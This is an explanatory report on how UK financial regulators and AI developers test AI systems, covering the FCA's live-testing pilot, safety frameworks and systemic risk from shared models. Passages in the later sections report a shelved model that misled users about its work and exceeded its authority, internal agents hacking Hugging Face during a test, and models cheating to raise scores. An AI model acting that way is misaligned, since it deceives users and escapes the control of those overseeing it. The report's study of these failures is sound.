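# Voluntary AI testing by companies, soft guidance and binding lifecycle duties under principles-based regulation

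## What are the three approaches, and what risks are they meant to control?

Banks, insurers and other financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, look for fraud, write software and help decide who can borrow. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 86% of the 196 UK firms that replied reported using AI (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). Someone has to check that these systems work and don't hurt people, and a regulator can approach this in roughly three ways. It can leave the testing to companies, publish guidance on how to test well, or impose legal duties that apply to a system from design to shutdown.

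UK finance is a useful case for comparing the three approaches because people there are debating all of them. The FCA supervises how financial firms treat customers and how markets behave. The Bank of England is responsible for the stability of the financial system and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, for the soundness of banks and insurers.

### Principles and detailed rules

Detailed rules specify what a firm must do, such as printing a particular warning on an advertisement or answering a complaint within a set number of weeks, so anyone can check whether the firm complied. Principles-based regulation sets a broad outcome or standard and lets the firm work out how to meet it. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) shows why a regulator might want this. A financial promotion can contain every required disclaimer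 and still mislead overall, so it would pass a checklist but breach a principle that promotions must be fair and clear. But principles also create uncertainty, because no yes-or-no test settles whether a firm "delivered good outcomes". The firm has to make a judgement, and a supervisor may later disagree with it.

In its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), the FCA calls its regulatory approach "principles-based and outcomes-focused" and commits to relying on existing frameworks instead of writing rules specific to AI. That description fits two categories in *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025), which separates regimes that offer general principles from regimes that enforce results. The paper puts the European Union's AI Act in a separate category, for laws that sort AI systems by risk and impose stricter supervision on the riskier ones.

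The FCA's main principle for ordinary customers is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. Mondaq's *New FCA Principle 12 Consumer Duty* quotes the central requirement: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Under this principle, the FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty* requires firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives. Further rules cover product design, price and value, customers' understanding, and support. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.1 Application and purpose* holds firms throughout to the standard one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm doing the same business.

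Although the Duty is framed as a principle, it binds firms, and parts of it are fairly specific. A firm that designs a product must put it through an approval process before selling it, make sure the design does not adversely affect groups of customers in the target market, review the product regularly, and act if it finds a problem. The FCA adds that the three obligations apply throughout a product's lifecycle. But the product is the loan or the savings account, so if an AI system sits behind it, the firm has to work out for itself what the Duty implies for that system. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026) explains that the FCA opened a consultation on the Duty's scope in June 2026, after firms, especially in wholesale markets, complained that it had spread further than the regulator intended.

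The Senior Managers Regime holds individual managers accountable. It is the top tier of a wider scheme that began in 2016 and reached the rest of the sector in stages through to 2019, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). Regulators vet senior managers, and each one has a written statement of responsibilities, as the FCA's *SYSC 23.3 Overview of the senior managers and certification regime* describes. Simmons & Simmons' *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* lists three conditions for a regulator to act against a manager personally: the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for that activity at the time, and the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A head of lending is therefore not automatically liable when a model goes wrong, but does need to be able to show what they did about it.

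None of this mentions a technology, and the FCA thinks it doesn't need to. Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* reports that, at firms under the enhanced version of the regime, the FCA counts any use of AI in an area as part of the responsible manager's job. David Geale, an FCA executive director, told MPs that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers, according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*.

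### A bank's lending agent, from design to retirement

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to process loan applications. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions, such as making payments or calling other software. The bank's agent reads the application, requests a credit report, compares the stated income with bank statements, and decides whether to accept the application, refuse it or pass it to a person. If it accepts, it sets the amount, interest rate and term. The bank bought access to the underlying model from an AI company. That company is the model's provider, meaning it develops the system or puts it on the market, and the bank is the deployer, meaning it uses the system in its own work.

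The FCA illustrates its testing pilot with a similar case, a lender with a predictive model that it has either developed or bought. An agent that sets terms by itself goes beyond that example and beyond what most UK firms do. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents to the 2026 survey were deploying agents, but only 2% had any with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to do things like approving customer outcomes or initiating payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe only those firms. Bought-in models, by contrast, are common, and third-party systems made up 53% of those the survey classed as high-materiality, roughly the ones that matter most.

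The agent passes through eight stages. In *design*, the bank decides what the agent is for and what it may do, such as whether it may reject an applicant without human review. *Data* covers both the records the model learned from and those the agent reads when a customer applies. In *development*, the AI company trains the model, and the bank adds instructions, tools and limits. *Testing* might mean running the agent on last year's applications and comparing its decisions with what happened to the loans. *Release* makes the agent available to customers, perhaps a few hundred at first.

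The longer part of the lifecycle begins with *monitoring*, which means watching approvals, defaults and complaints while the agent works. *Change* is any alteration to the agent, from a reworded instruction to a new version of the underlying model, which the AI company may issue on its own timetable. *Retirement* means switching the agent off, but its loans may run for years afterwards, and someone must still be able to explain them.

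The bank doesn't see all eight equally well, because the AI company holds much of the data and does much of the development. As a result, firms now negotiate for audit rights, information about training data and model limitations, and terms on model updates in their contracts, according to Lewis Silkin. The checks also need to cover more than the model. The FCA defines an AI system as an ecosystem of people, processes and technologies, so the loan officer who takes the referred cases is part of the system too.

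### The three approaches

In company-led evaluation, the company that builds or uses an AI system chooses the measures, runs the tests and decides what result is good enough. A regulator may advise, but the company still makes these decisions. For example, in AI Live Testing, a voluntary FCA pilot, selected firms test AI on real customers with regulatory and technical support.

Soft guidance means published expectations, frameworks or examples of good practice that are not themselves law. A recent example is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that one firm in the FCA document used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers first. Other firms had deployed tools before deciding who governed them, and had no clear route for escalating risks when they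 emerged. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the document creates no new regulatory expectations but strongly suggests that AI is becoming a higher supervisory priority. A bank would not break the law by ignoring the guidance, but it might face difficult questions from the regulator later if its customers were harmed in a way the guidance had described.

A binding lifecycle duty is a legal obligation, backed by sanctions, that applies at one or more stages between an AI system's design and its retirement, even if only at release. The EU AI Act is the standard example. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

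### Three choices that the debate merges

The approaches involve at least three separate choices: whether the check is voluntary or binding, whether the company or an outsider runs it, and whether it happens before release or throughout the system's life. Existing arrangements combine these choices in various ways, so they don't fit on the single scale, from relaxed self-testing to strict European law, that much of the debate uses.

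| Arrangement | Must the firm do it? | Who runs the check? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Live Testing | No | The firm, with FCA support | Before release and during a live trial |
| Product approval and review under the Consumer Duty | Yes | The firm | Before sale and regularly afterwards |
| Evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Yes | The model's provider | Covers risks from development through to use |
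| Bank of England simulations of AI in markets | No duty on firms | A public authority | Not tied to any one system's release |

People tend to forget the second and third rows, in which the requirements are binding and the company assesses its own work.

People who object to "voluntary, company-run testing" are often objecting to different parts of the phrase. Some worry that a bank won't test its lending agent at all, which a legal duty to test would address. That duty wouldn't help if the concern is that the bank will judge its own agent too leniently or can't see what happens outside the bank. Those problems call for an outside tester. The agent may also behave differently in March than it did in the January trial, and neither a legal duty nor an outside tester helps much with that unless someone is still checking the agent in March.

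Kurshan and colleagues divide the second choice into more parts than most. They propose controls beside each model, a governance layer across the firm, regulator-hosted software that monitors the sector for patterns, and independent auditors. A legislature could make any of these compulsory or optional. The two sides are closer on timing than the tone of the debate suggests, since the FCA now says that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports.

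### Systemic risk, bias and agentic failure

Systemic risk is risk to a whole system, such as a financial market, that arises from how its parts interact or from what they share. Suppose ten large lenders buy the same model. When unemployment rises, the model lowers its ratings of the same kind of borrower at all ten, and they all stop lending to those people in the same month. Each lender's decision may be sensible on its own, but together they deepen the downturn. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recounts that in 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated markets among AI's vulnerabilities. The Bank of England is running simulations that focus on "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

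The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. Article 55(1), which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, obliges providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them adversarially (try to make them misbehave) and reduce systemic risks at Union level. The Act applies the phrase to the most capable general-purpose models, and the risks need not involve banking. The ten lenders above could cause a credit crunch with a modest scoring model that falls well outside the EU category. Below, "systemic risk" alone has the financial meaning, and "model with systemic risk" has the EU meaning.

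Bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in how an AI system treats or affects groups of people. A proof by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, supplies a good example. Their cautious lender starts from an estimate of each applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a margin for uncertainty:

score = estimate − (caution × uncertainty)

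In an invented example, two applicants are equally likely to repay, and the agent estimates 70 for each. The first has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 2, while the second has a short one (a "thin file") and an uncertainty of 6. With caution set at 2, their scores are 66 and 58, so if the pass mark is 60, only the first applicant gets the loan. If people from one group mostly have thin files, the agent will turn that group away more often than its creditworthiness warrants. The agent would still pass a check that equal scores always get equal decisions. A lender might answer that caution about the unknown is legitimate, so the argument depends heavily on what "unjustified" means in the definition.

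Agentic failure is harm from an agent's sequence of actions, or from its interaction with other agents, tools or people. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe one form, in which individually valid permissions combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. Suppose the lending agent may approve up to £20,000 alone, and may also split an application in two when a customer wants two products. Instructed to cut waiting times, it receives a request for £35,000 and issues two loans of £17,500. Each step is within its powers, but the lending never gets the human review the bank wanted. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats such cases as a reason to place technical limits on what an agent can do, because a policy of reviewing its decisions cannot be sufficient.

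### What the two sides hold

Critics argue that voluntary, company-run evaluation cannot deal with these failures. A bank that tests its own agent learns nothing about the other nine lenders. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues prove that every component can pass its own check while the joint outcome discriminates, and Kurshan and colleagues argue that validating a system once is inadequate when its behaviour keeps changing. The Royal Statistical Society supports the FCA's pilot but warns that firms may treat taking part as approval, despite the disclaimers. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to drop a "wait and see" approach and run AI stress tests (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026).

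The regulators reply that firms already owe binding duties whatever technology they use, and that the existing rulebook is flexible enough to cover AI (Linklaters, *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*). The FCA adds that regulators need to adapt quickly because the technology is changing fast, and that its approach leaves firms room to innovate. According to Legal 500, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told the committee in October 2026 that the priority was to use existing powers fully, and the FCA is not yet asking for new ones. Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden rejected the "wait and see" label in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

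## How does voluntary company-run evaluation work, and do companies follow through?

The FCA designed AI Live Testing for firms that have nearly finished building an AI system. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also test their products before release, under frameworks they write themselves. There is much more evidence on whether frontier developers keep their promises than on how the FCA's pilot has gone.

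### AI Live Testing, from application to real customers

If the bank with the lending agent wants to take part, the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* requires it to show that the agent matters to financial services, is likely to further the FCA's objectives, could help the UK economy grow, and has a working proof of concept. The bank must also be no more than a few months from launch, and must already have identified the risks specific to its agent, done some testing, and worked out how to test the agent on live customers against those risks. A panel from across the FCA chooses among eligible applicants, looking for a mix of large and small firms and for uses that are new to the market.

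If the bank gets a place, it starts with a discovery phase, in which it goes through the agent with FCA staff and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems and is the FCA's technical partner. They discuss what the agent is supposed to achieve, who oversees it, how it works, how secure it is, which parts the bank has outsourced, and how the agent might affect customers and markets. They aim to agree on the main risks and on safeguards for the trial.

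In the next stage, framework validation, the FCA and Advai examine the bank's plan for testing the agent before and after release. They look at the test methods, the limits on the agent, the data the bank will monitor and whether the plan is feasible, and they judge it largely by how well it addresses the agreed risks. If the bank had listed unfair refusals of people with little credit history as a risk, but planned to monitor only the overall approval rate, they should spot the gap at this stage.

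The bank then runs the live test itself. It deploys the agent to customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures, typically for about six months, and the participants then assess the findings together. During the test, the FCA may ask for monitoring data. It may also give the bank individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule where appropriate, which is a real incentive to take part. The FCA can end the bank's participation at any time, but it would have to use its ordinary powers to stop the bank from using the agent.

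The pilot's terms exclude auditing, technical certification and checks of compliance with other frameworks. A bank that completes the pilot has received expert advice on its testing, but no certification of its agent.

The pilot is also small. It has included 14 firms, while roughly 170 reported using AI in the 2026 survey, which didn't cover the whole sector. The FCA chose seven firms for the first cohort, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and many of their projects were for ordinary customers, such as help with debts, financial advice and complaints handling. A second cohort of eight, among them Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026, with uses that include payments by AI agents and detecting money laundering, according to the FCA (2026). Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both cohorts.

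The FCA planned to publish its evaluation of the pilot in late 2026 but now expects to do so in the first quarter of 2027. Its October report on good and poor practice drew partly on the pilot, but until the evaluation appears, little evidence is available beyond what participants choose to publish.

GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes the payments company's trial of a checkout inside a chat window, which went live in September 2026 with Trussell, a charity that supports food banks. Donors could ask the agent about the charity, then set up and authorise a regular Direct Debit donation in the same conversation. GoCardless found that it couldn't script these conversations in advance and had to refine the design as it watched real ones. It also says the trial "validated" its hypothesis that direct bank payments suit AI agents best. This is weak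 evidence, because GoCardless sells direct bank payments and gives no error rates or comparison with cards.

### The case for the pilot and the statisticians' doubts

When the FCA proposed the pilot in April 2025, 67 organisations and firms responded. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports strong support. The best argument in it is that live testing, unlike ordinary testing, shows how a system handles changing data, the firm's older software, and customers who don't behave like the test set. Many firms also said that their AI projects work technically but stall because of uncertainty about the rules or a shortage of skills. They had principles such as fairness and robustness but little guidance on how to measure them, and working through a real case with the regulator could help them learn how.

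A few respondents said that senior managers hesitate because nobody is sure what "reasonable steps" means for an AI system. One firm said that people expect an AI system to be perfect or nearly perfect, even when it would do better than a human. Respondents hoped that "regulatory comfort", such as individual guidance, would make it less risky to go first. They also wanted the FCA to keep the pilot separate from its supervision of the same firms, presumably because firms won't volunteer their failures to a regulator that may punish them.

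Only 15 of the 67 respondents were regulated firms. The other 52 included consultancies, AI specialists and companies that sell compliance technology, some of which could profit if testing becomes more common. Advai was one of the respondents. This mix makes the responses a poor measure of how much banks and insurers want the scheme, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

Many of the same respondents doubted that anyone can test these systems adequately. Almost all of them pointed out that an AI system can give different results for identical inputs, and some said that a system can behave very differently in live use from how it behaved when the firm validated it. Firms that buy in their models may be unable to find out about known biases or margins of error, and the supplier may keep updating the model without telling them. Respondents also asked what result is good enough, such as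 whether accuracy should be 90% or 95%, and whether the system has to match a human or beat one. In AI Live Testing, the firm still decides this, with advice.

The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Response to Financial Conduct Authority Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) helps explain why the choice between 90% and 95% is harder than it looks. The Society complains that developers rarely report uncertainty intervals, the range within which the true figure plausibly lies. For a simple accuracy test, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

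margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of decisions the system got right and n is the number of cases. If the lending agent gets 90 out of 100 past applications right, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The test can't distinguish an agent that is 90% accurate from one that is 95% accurate. With 1,000 applications, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. Even this range accounts only for chance in which applications the bank picked. The Society notes that results also change with the version of the model, the portion of the data held back for testing, and small changes to the numbers inside the model.

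It raises two further technical problems. First, developers compare many models on a few public datasets, so the whole industry can end up tuning its models to those datasets, and the model that scores best on them may do badly elsewhere. Second, the world changes after a model is trained. The further live data drifts from the training data, the more erratic the model can become, which is a reason to keep measuring its performance after launch.

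The Society supported the proposal but bluntly criticised it as vague. It said the plan would be "reckless" if the aim was to speed up deployment and see what went wrong. It asked who would be liable for any costs, said the proposal seemed "more of a voluntary, light-weight review process", and wondered whether "live testing" was the right name. The FCA's later terms partly address these concerns by requiring firms to discuss risks, safeguards and a way of handling harm with the FCA before the live phase, but they don't allocate liability. After the pilot, GoCardless was still asking who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

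### How frontier developers test their own models

A safety framework is a document that states which dangers an AI developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Typical dangers include a model that can carry out cyberattacks or copy itself to other computers without help. The framework sets thresholds for these capabilities, and the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards to a model that reaches one before releasing it.

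Testers try to get a model to do the most harmful things it can, a process called elicitation. A model that refuses a dangerous request during testing might still comply for a more skilful user, so the leading developers also test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and connect it to software tools that make it more capable. They also give some outside testers access and pay people who find flaws. Senior staff then use the results to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks, but the company's leadership can override it.

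Most of these details come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The thresholds are rarely numerical, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one. Reviewers found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. They also found almost no truly independent review of any company's tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely.

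A company can also rewrite its framework, and in 2025 and 2026 the leading developers did. The most important changes concern promises to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. The Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own.

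Developers have some reason to make their safety promises depend on what rivals do. If one careful company stops and its rivals don't, a less careful company may build the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would support a pause that bound all the major developers at once on terms that others could verify. But conditional promises are weak, because if every company makes the same one, a single reckless competitor frees them all from it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

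Some of the revisions added protection. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta described its risks in more detail, and Anthropic committed to outside reviews. Laws in the EU and some US states now apply to parts of this work, which is probably partly why the documents have become fuller even as the promises to pause have become weaker.

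### Have AI companies kept their promises?

The promises that AI companies made to the White House provide the most direct test of whether they follow through. Seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect the files that contain a model, and report publicly on safety.

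*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and grades each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two people graded every item separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 grades and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

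Scores varied widely between commitments. Companies did best on marking audio and images as AI-generated, but half the companies don't make models that produce either and so passed by default. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks the commitment named. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model files, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.) No company satisfied the item on helping citizens understand the technology.

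These scores measure disclosure, and a company may keep a commitment without publishing evidence that it did. That is especially likely with security, where full openness would help attackers. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence at all. A more serious problem, which Wang and colleagues recognise, is that the scores can't show whether a company changed anything because of its promise. A firm that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 gets the same credit as one that started because it had signed.

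*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how open they are about 100 items, from the data and computing power behind a model to its effects after release. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Some of the fall since 2024 comes from the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the items, made several of them harder, and scored four companies for the first time. But there was also some real decline in disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

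According to the index, companies usually publish plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had already seen the questions.

The AI Safety Index covers more ground and relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded each company using evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' official reports as true. A more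 lenient panel might have given every company a grade higher. The specific findings are harder to dismiss, such as that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help a person cause harm.

These rankings depend heavily on the choice of questions. OpenAI came first of 16 companies on the White House commitments, but second from last in the transparency index among the six companies scored in all three editions. It seems that the large developers do a good part of what they promise, especially when the promise is specific and easy to keep, and that outsiders can't check much of the rest.

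### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's own tests showed that it had become worse in two ways.

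GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and exceeded its authority more often, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would press on with a task without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that stops to ask too often becomes lazy and gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy but fell short of OpenAI's safety standard.

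This is the best single piece of evidence that company-run testing can work. The tests found a problem, and OpenAI listened to the people who found it. It gave up a finished product the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products, without a regulator ordering it to. That would be hard to explain if company tests were only for show.

OpenAI may have shelved the model partly because it was under unusual pressure after a summer of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Earlier that month, the head of Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Releasing a model that OpenAI knew to be more deceptive would have been awkward. The Journal also called this a rare case for a major developer. OpenAI set the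 standard itself, so it could have set a lower one. The public hears about models that companies shelve, but may not hear about those that did poorly on a test and were sold anyway.

A check before release also doesn't cover models that a company never intends to release. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. Mint reports that many of the known incidents involved such internal models. OpenAI has since added monitoring, which caught a later incident within 15 minutes.

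OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. By December, the AI safety startup Gray Swan had tested the model independently of OpenAI. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model it compared, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. Cheating on a task is somewhat different from the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but the result does suggest that the delay did some good.

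### Who volunteers?

OpenAI is one of the developers that test most, which illustrates a problem with judging any voluntary scheme by its members. Firms choose whether to join, which economists call self-selection, so those that join may already differ from the rest.

Comparing companies that join a voluntary testing pilot with those that don't can be misleading. Suppose 20 out of 100 lenders test their AI carefully and 2% of their systems fail badly, while the other 80 are careless and 10% of theirs fail badly. If ten of the careful lenders join a pilot that has no effect, members will have a failure rate of 2%, compared with about 9% for everyone else, and the pilot will look very effective.

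AI Live Testing is designed to select careful firms, and excludes any that haven't identified their risks or done any testing. But when the FCA looked at the wider industry in 2026, it found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, according to the National Law Review. Those firms need the most help but wouldn't qualify. So if all 14 participants do well, the FCA will need to compare them with similar firms before it can credit the pilot. Firms that met the entry criteria but didn't get a place would be a good comparison group.

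The studies of AI developers show the same pattern. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before Wang and colleagues scored them, so the extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. In the AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, ahead of the four that didn't. Part of their lead comes from the credit the index gives for answering, but the companies that volunteered least are also the ones outsiders know least about.

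In other industries, however, the worst firms have sometimes been the ones to join voluntary programmes. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry set up after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the emissions that factories had to report to the US government. The firms that joined tended to pollute more than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members, or more slowly by some estimates.

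A firm with poor practices has an obvious reason to join a voluntary programme that has a good reputation and no penalties. The Royal Statistical Society raises the same problem when it worries that firms will treat a place in AI Live Testing as approval. The FCA's entry conditions partly guard against this, but they also keep out the firms with the weakest testing. The White House commitments had neither entry conditions nor any mechanism for checking what companies did.

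Later research on Responsible Care found mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for self-selection and still found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants, with chemicals weighted by toxicity. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds.

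A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, a bank's own tests should be best at catching failures that lose the bank money, such as an agent lending to people who can't repay. The bank has much less reason to check whether its agent turns away borrowers who would have repaid, or causes problems at other banks.

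## Can one company's tests reveal a risk to the whole system?

Even a bank that wants to know whether its lending agent causes problems elsewhere can't find out by testing the agent, because the effects depend on how many other lenders use the same model, what their systems are doing at the time, and how money and services flow between them.

### Ten lenders and one model

Suppose ten lenders each test their AI system and find that it fails on 1% of days, for example by rejecting nearly every applicant until someone notices. Each lender accepts the risk because its staff can process applications by hand on three or four days a year.

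If the ten systems have nothing in common, their failures are independent and the probabilities multiply. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is:

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

At that rate, the average wait would be about 20 million times the age of the universe. Now suppose all ten lenders use the same model and every failure comes from it. Whenever one lender fails, the other nine fail too, so the chance that all ten fail together is 1%, and borrowers can't get a loan from any of them on three or four days a year.

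| | Ten unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular lender fails on a given day | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of lenders failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one lender fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Each lender's own test gives the same result in both cases, because it measures only the figure in the first row. Even a better or longer test would only give a more precise estimate of that 1%.

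When many firms rely on the same model, this is usually called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant one variety of a crop and can lose it to one disease. Sharing a model can be a reasonable choice. In the table, the shared model causes trouble on far fewer days, and it may also be better than anything the lenders could build themselves. If it failed on only 0.1% of days, customers would face a tenth as many failures overall, though all ten lenders would still fail together about once every three years. Whether sharing is better overall depends on how much worse it is for ten lenders to fail at once than one at a time, when a rejected borrower can apply to another lender. An individual lender has little reason to consider this, since its own system is down for the same number of days whether or not the others fail with it.

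Most real cases fall between the two columns. Suppose the ten lenders use different models but the same cloud supplier. Each lender still fails on 1% of days, but a supplier outage takes down all ten on 0.1% of days, and the rest of each lender's failures are due to its own faults. Although only a tenth of each lender's failures have a shared cause, the chance that all ten fail on the same day rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 1 in 1,000.

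### When every system works as intended

AI systems can also do harm together without any of them failing. This can happen when each does exactly what its owner wants, but all of them react to the same signal in the same way.

Suppose ten investment funds each tell an AI agent to sell the fund's shares in a company if the price falls by 5%. Each fund tests its agent on past prices and finds that selling early limits its losses. But past prices don't move when the agent sells. In the real market, bad news takes the price from 100 to 95 and all ten agents sell. If each sale pushes the price down by another 1, the ten sales take it to 85, and investors who had set their limit at 10% sell too. The funds lose more than they expected from their tests, although no agent has malfunctioned.

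In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the part of the Bank of England that looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, said that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Firms and regulators would then have less time to respond, even if each system works as intended. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning about bank runs that month, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A saver would welcome an agent that moves money out at the first sign of trouble, but if most savers have one, a bank could lose its deposits faster than it can raise cash. The bank wouldn't discover this risk by testing its own AI, because the agents belong to its customers.

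Barr was also concerned about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Models from different companies may react alike if they have learned from much the same text, in which case counting suppliers would make the market look more varied than it is.

Experiments offer some fairly reassuring evidence on whether AI traders follow the crowd. One laboratory study repeated an experiment that had used human traders. The researchers simulated 32 traders by averaging the answers of four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025. Each trader received a private hint containing good or bad news about an asset and could see earlier trades. A trader who uses the hint buys on good news and sells on bad, while one who herds copies the majority. The AI traders relied mainly on their hints and herded less than the humans had. However, when following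 others was the profitable choice, the researchers could get them to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. Investment funds would probably give their agents a similar instruction.

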